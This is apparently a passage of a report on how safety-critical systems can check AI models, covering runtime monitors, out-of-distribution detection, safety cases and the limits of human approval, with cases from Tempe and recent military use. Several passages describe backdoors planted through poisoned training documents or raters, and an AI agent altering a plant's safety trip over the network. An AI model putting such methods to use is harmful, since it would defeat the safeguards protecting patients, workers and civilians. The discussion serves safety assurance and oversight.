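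Perception errors are a bigger problem. If a driving model overlooks a pedestrian, a monitor that checks the planned path against the model's own list of nearby objects will find the path clear. Zheng and colleagues write that later reasoning may be formally correct about a world model that is wrong. A separate radar might detect the pedestrian, but no instrument can directly measure whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, or whether an intercepted phrase means what the translation says. Simple checks on such outputs catch only some errors. For example, a program can reject ten times the usual dose of a drug, but it will pass the usual dose of the wrong drug. A checker that could detect the wrong drug would have to assess the patient's illness, and would probably be another model that needed the same evidence as the first.

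The two parts can also share a fault. If the pump's controller and the trip read the same sensor, a stuck sensor will give both a wrong reading. If staff can change the trip point over the plant's network, an intruder, or an AI agent with access to the network, may be able to change it too. On the F-16, a faulty navigation unit could have made the rescue system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground, so the designers added hardware and software tests for such failures. A language model used to check another can also share its faults, because the two have so much training data in common.

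Users may switch off a monitor that intervenes too readily. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and counted an intervention as a nuisance unless it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. The system could wait that long because the designers knew exactly how an F-16 climbs, whereas nobody can describe so exactly how a patient responds to treatment.

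### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Where no instrument can measure the hazard, engineers can try to detect inputs that don't resemble the model's training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. When the system finds such an input, it can slow down, call a person or hand over to a safe controller. One common method turns each input into a list of numbers that describe its features, then flags the input if it is too far from the training examples.

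Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review dozens of these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They note that an input can be unfamiliar in different ways. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may include too few examples for the model to learn it.

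Detectors of unfamiliar inputs struggle most with near misses, such as two diseases that look almost the same on a scan. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned web pictures, has picked out near misses with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar categories. Engineers can't name a category that nobody has thought of. An unfamiliar input can also be safe. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings can still work well under a black one, but a crude detector would flag the ceiling as unfamiliar.

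Even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of those but flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. In a million inputs, it will catch 950 unfamiliar ones, miss 50 and raise about 50,000 false alarms. About 98 per cent of its warnings will be wrong, and a car that braked at every warning would be undrivable.

It is hard to define what counts as unfamiliar to a foundation model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on broad web data has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026) lists the practical obstacles: the training data are often private, they are so broad that researchers struggle to find anything outside them, and training in several stages leaves it unclear which data should define "familiar". To get a clean test, *At the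 Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to train a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, and then add the mistakes. Hodge and colleagues warn that a foundation model used as a detector may already have seen the supposedly unfamiliar examples in training, which compromises its ability to detect them.

They also report that fine-tuning can make detection less robust, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, finds that it can help. One method compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a version fine-tuned for a particular job. Text that resembles the fine-tuning data should become much more probable after fine-tuning, and other text should not. This method looks more promising for a hospital or a plant because it defines "familiar" by the buyer's own data, which the buyer can inspect.

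None of this gives much protection against poisoning. If an attacker has planted a trigger phrase in 250 training documents, an input containing that phrase will, if anything, look more like the training data.

### Advice for industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025) announced voluntary guidance on industrial AI, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC. The nine agencies involved included partners from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models are unreliable and tend to make things up.

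The agencies list other risks that would apply to any learned model. Such a model may become less accurate as the plant's processes change, and engineers may be unable to work out why it made a mistake. It may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, and its false alarms may distract operators from real ones.

The guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into layers, to show where each kind of AI typically belongs.

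| Level | What is there | AI use the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train mainly predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Mainly predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
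| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows and analyse data |

The entry for level 1 shows that the agencies accept machine learning in some safety-related work, such as a small, single-purpose model that helps hold a process in a safe state. They place language models in the office, where other people and systems can catch a mistake before it moves a valve.

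Where a plant uses AI, the agencies want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, and plan in advance how to bypass or replace it. They should also log the AI's inputs and outputs. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network. The agencies also want plants to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

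Under this advice, a language model in the plant's office could recommend a pump speed to an operator. Letting it set the speed directly would go against the agencies' caution, even with the pressure trip in place. That caution is reasonable if the trip is the only safeguard, because the trip would not protect against a water shortage.

### Outputs that can be checked in full

EASA has applied similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that people can depend on it for a particular task. Qualification may be unnecessary if the tool's outputs are fully and independently checked. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

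This works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A language model can write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and a small proof-checking program can accept or reject the proof. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach, with the reasons for any rejection returned to the model so it can try again. People then need to trust only the specification and the checker, whatever data the model was trained on. But the specification can be wrong. If the model drafts that too, the result may be consistent but leave out an important exception.

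Many useful outputs are harder to check. If a model summarises 5,000 maintenance records, an engineer has to read them all to confirm that it left out nothing important, so the summary saves her no time. If she skims a few records and approves the summary, she has not fully verified it, and by EASA's reasoning the tool would need qualification.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

The developers of the runway camera might have good data records, encouraging test results and a monitor, but someone still has to decide whether these make the system safe enough. Engineers use a safety case to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting, as Waymo does for each release. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

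A common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the main claim is that the display will point a pilot to the wrong place, without warning, on no more than one approach in 100,000. The argument is that this can happen only if the network misplaces the runway and a monitor misses the mistake. The monitor compares the network's answer with the aircraft's satellite position and a survey of the runway. If the network is wrong on at most one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses at most one in 100 of those mistakes, the combined rate is at most one in 100,000, provided the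 two failures are independent.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The training data suit the declared conditions | Flight logs, corner positions checked against the survey, photographs counted for each condition | There are no photographs with low winter sun |
| The network is wrong on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | No mistakes in 3,000 approaches to airports held back from training | All the test flights were in summer |
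| The monitor misses at most 1 mistake in 100 | It caught all 300 mistakes that testers introduced | Real mistakes may be smaller than the testers' |
| The two fail independently | They use separate computers and sensors | The survey used to check the training labels also supplies the monitor |

The last piece of counter-evidence could ruin the case. If the survey records the start of the tarmac at some airport instead of the displaced threshold, the network may have learned that error from its labels, and the monitor will not detect it because it uses the same survey. Multiplying the two failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both fail together. Safety engineers call such a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. Engineers preparing a good case search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Here they could supply the monitor with data from a second, independent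 survey. They could deal with the missing winter photographs by collecting some, or by forbidding use of the display when the sun is low.

As with the two scanners, the developers could find this fault only because they had kept records, which they would not have for a model trained on web data.

### The dispute over safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the term without following the original method. In DeepMind's framework, for example, developers set a target for how robust their safeguards should be "based on a safety case". In the older practice, the target is set first, based on a decision about how much risk society will tolerate, and developers then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. If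 developers use the same document to choose the target and argue that they have met it, they are in effect deciding what risk is acceptable.

They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the companies have not defined the term or stated a probability. They think red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, is a poor substitute for a methodical search for hazards. Fault tree analysis, for example, starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

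Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, want frontier safety cases to continue but share several of these complaints. One published example links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Many of the cases also consider only whether to release a finished model. The York group argues that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not merely because the test aircraft did not crash. Without such care during development, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

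Those who write safety cases for these models reply that the traditional method does not suit the technology. Lee and colleagues explain that reactor engineers start from a specification and can identify hazards systematically, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may be no agreed right answers to test against, so developers often argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. The supplier may also change the model without asking the organisation that uses it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose templates for safety cases that developers keep revising as new test results and incidents come in. Buhl and co-authors, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, wrote that there was "still little clarity" about what frontier safety cases would look like.

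This reply explains why the cases are hard to write, but it does not justify leaving out the threshold. "No worse than the present arrangement" can be a good claim if someone has measured how often that arrangement fails and a regulator has accepted that rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many of the human or automated systems used for comparison were never formally certified.

The two sides also address partly different dangers. Many frontier safety cases cover what a general-purpose model might do for any user, such as help make a weapon. A hospital or a water plant needs a case about its own equipment, patients and staff, which the model developer cannot write. For the pump, the argument that the vessel will not burst could leave out the model's training data. The argument for a model that reads X-rays with no independent check would have to rest almost entirely on the data and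 the tests.

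## Whether human approval is a sufficient check

When no instrument can check a model's output, organisations usually ask a person to check it. For example, a radiologist confirms the finding, an operator accepts the pump speed, or a commander approves the strike. Human approval can sometimes make up for unverified data, but less often than the phrase "a human in the loop" implies. The critics go too far in their fourth premise, which is that human approval cannot make up for unverified data either.

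### What an approver needs

Suppose a hospital's language model recommends doses and a pharmacist has to approve each one. She needs enough time to check them, but if 400 recommendations arrive in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. She also needs information that did not come through the model. If the model misreads a baby's weight as 70 kilograms instead of 7 and shows 70 in its summary, the dose will look right. She has to know enough to recognise a wrong dose for that patient. Finally, she needs the authority to refuse. A reject button is not enough if every refusal holds up the ward and her manager counts refusals, because she will learn to approve doses she would otherwise reject.

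A person who approves each dose is doing the job of a runtime monitor, but how often they miss an error may depend on how rare errors are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Approving a dose is a different task, but if the same thing happens there, people will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves.

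If a model is wrong once in 100 times and a human checker misses 30 per cent of its mistakes, three mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations will get through, down from ten without the checker. But a safeguard that fails on three demands in ten would not qualify even for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which allows one in ten.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors saw only sound recommendations, while the other half saw three that were sound and three in which the researchers had put deliberate errors. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73.3 per cent. All the doctors had completed 20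 hours of training in the use of AI and were free to ignore the advice.

The experiment had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The doctors also had only a written case and could not examine the patient. On the other hand, errors in half the cases should have made them suspicious, and a doctor who has seen a model give good advice for months has less reason to suspect it.

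Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make their approval a sufficient check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
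|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers had the image in front of them, so they did not lack information. The suggestion apparently changed what they made of it.

Reliance on a system may also erode the skills an approver needs. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

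Designers can reduce automation bias by making people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, for example by having them decide first or wait for the advice. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received it with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least, so a hospital that adopted one would probably have to justify it to its staff.

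Even a careful approver can make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain where the people were more accurate than the AI and to lose where the AI was more accurate, presumably because people overruled it when it was right. Approval can therefore improve a very good model only so much, and to find that limit a hospital has to measure how well its staff perform alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well they perform together.

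### The safety operator in Tempe

An approver at least has to do something before the machine acts, whereas a monitor only has to watch, and if they stop watching, hours may pass before anything happens.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

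The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting because it raised too many false alarms. The design relied on the operator during that second, but the alert did not sound until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

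The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to slow down. They named the operator's distraction as the immediate cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn. It could have checked video of its operators at work, but rarely did.

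The operator had a clear view, a driving licence and full authority to brake, but she was not paying attention. It is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay attentive for months just because they were told to.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs. A simple, single-purpose device would probably have been a better check than the person. The crash provides evidence about human monitors but little about web-scale data, which had no known part in it.

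### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on unnamed sources, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* states how many support each part.

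An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials. Four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air.

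Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the command nor the Pentagon answered its questions.

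If the sources are right, people did catch the error, which a defender of human approval can fairly count as a success. But they caught it very late, and only when somebody checked the information behind the report. Several people had presumably handled the report by then, and each additional reader added little because all of them were reading the same wrong statement. The standard format made this worse. An officer who receives a normal intelligence report assumes that an analyst has weighed the sources, and nothing in this one seems to have warned him otherwise.

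According to CNN's sources, cited in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, one of the wider causes is the lack of a common standard for verifying what these systems produce. Some officials also said AI was putting pressure on analysts to work faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These conditions leave the person approving an AI's output with less time and less ability to check it.

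Nothing published so far connects the mistake with the chatbot's training data. A model trained only on verified text could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the documents it was given.

### Targets by the thousand

The same war raised, on a larger scale, the question of how much time people have to approve each target. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The higher rate is equivalent to one target every 17 seconds.

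People could review every target before an attack, because the military does not attack every target it processes. According to Military Times, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 170 hours, or 21 people working an eight-hour shift, which the Pentagon could easily provide. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer can look at.

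In late February a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports two main failures: others missed an analyst's note, and computer systems did not exchange information.

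AI's role is in dispute. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter from three Democratic senators, who cite reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data. They want inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the ship. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor notes that the base was a fixed target of the kind planners select well in advance, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

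A reviewer who checked the coordinates against the same outdated record would have approved them, no matter how long the review took. A recent photograph or the missing note might have stopped the strike.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve each use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It allows such weapons, subject to reviews of their design and testing. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the wording may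 have changed.

The Pentagon's instructions on choosing targets are already changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revision from April 2026. The revision calls current practice "human in the loop", where a person initiates each action, and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible, since the revision does not say that AI initiates actions now. But the future systems would move people from the pharmacist's role to the one the operator had in Tempe.

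Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February 2026, its chief executive explained why the company would not drop two restrictions (Amodei, 2026). It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values, or fully autonomous weapons, for which he said frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough". He accepted that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and wrote that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

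The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", arguing partly that Congress and the courts set the limits on what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits is in effect making military policy. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the government, but maintains that a company may decline to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely. The Pentagon also has a practical objection. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's suppliers are weapons developers. The restrictions he describes go well beyond Amodei's two exceptions, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

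After the talks failed, the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI, according to Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* (2026). In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California threw out one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic could influence the model's behaviour because it trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the version already installed.

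Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely. The litigation is about the government's powers over its suppliers, so a final ruling would not settle whether frontier AI is reliable enough to control a weapon.

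Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on which weapons they are arguing about. Amodei uses "fully autonomous" for weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely". The Pentagon's directive also counts weapons as autonomous if an operator watches them and can override them. A drone that picked its own targets while somebody watched a screen would be autonomous under the directive, but perhaps not "fully autonomous" under Amodei's definition. If so, Anthropic's restriction would allow the kind of human supervision that failed in Tempe.

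### An objection that reliability would not answer

Amodei would have no stated reason to refuse if tests showed that a future model identified targets reliably enough, and if the proper guardrails existed. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker had already made a broader objection in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argue that military and safety-critical systems require traceability, a record of everything that went into development, so that someone can verify that no part of it has been compromised. Commercial foundation models have no such record for their data, or for the many people who label examples and rate answers during training.

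An enemy could plant a backdoor in a model through documents on the web or by getting a job rating its answers. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that debates about human control focus on the person who approves the decision and leave out the people involved earlier, any of whom could introduce a fault on purpose or by accident. They also object to the personal information in web-scale data, which could help an adversary find and target individuals. They suggest that armed forces may have to keep military AI completely separate from commercial models, though they concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes.

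They also differ on which uses to restrict. Their main concern is intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where a person nominally decides. Anthropic's contracts allowed intelligence analysis, which is the work that went wrong with the Chinese ship. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented that error.

Their argument is strongest for poisoning, because a commander cannot see a backdoor. It is weaker for ordinary errors. A traceable model could also have misread the ship's manifest, and a second analyst with the original intercepts could have corrected either model's error. No public evidence shows that anyone has poisoned a model in military use, but backdoors are hard to detect, so there might be no evidence even if someone had.

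### When approval adds safety and when it moves the blame

Human approval works best when the person has information that the model lacks. The clinicians in Nairobi had examined their patients before AI Consult gave feedback, and Utah's physicians could ask for a laboratory result that the AI had not collected. Approval also works better when refusing has few consequences. Delaying a prescription by a day rarely hurts anyone, but a commander who refuses a strike may let a missile launcher escape and then have to explain that to his superiors.

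An organisation can measure how often its approvers catch errors. At airports, software occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the scan of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could likewise add wrong doses to a pharmacist's queue, provided that the system withdrew them before they reached a patient. If the pharmacist caught 95 of 100, the hospital could report that rate in its safety case. The planted errors should also help her stay alert, because she would see mistakes more often. But they would have to resemble the model's real mistakes, and nobody has a full list of those.

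Without a figure of this kind, an approver may do little except take responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but the approver protects the company and the technology instead.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over Herzberg's death. Uber had suppressed the emergency braking, removed the second operator and seldom checked on the one who remained. Prosecutors charged that operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.
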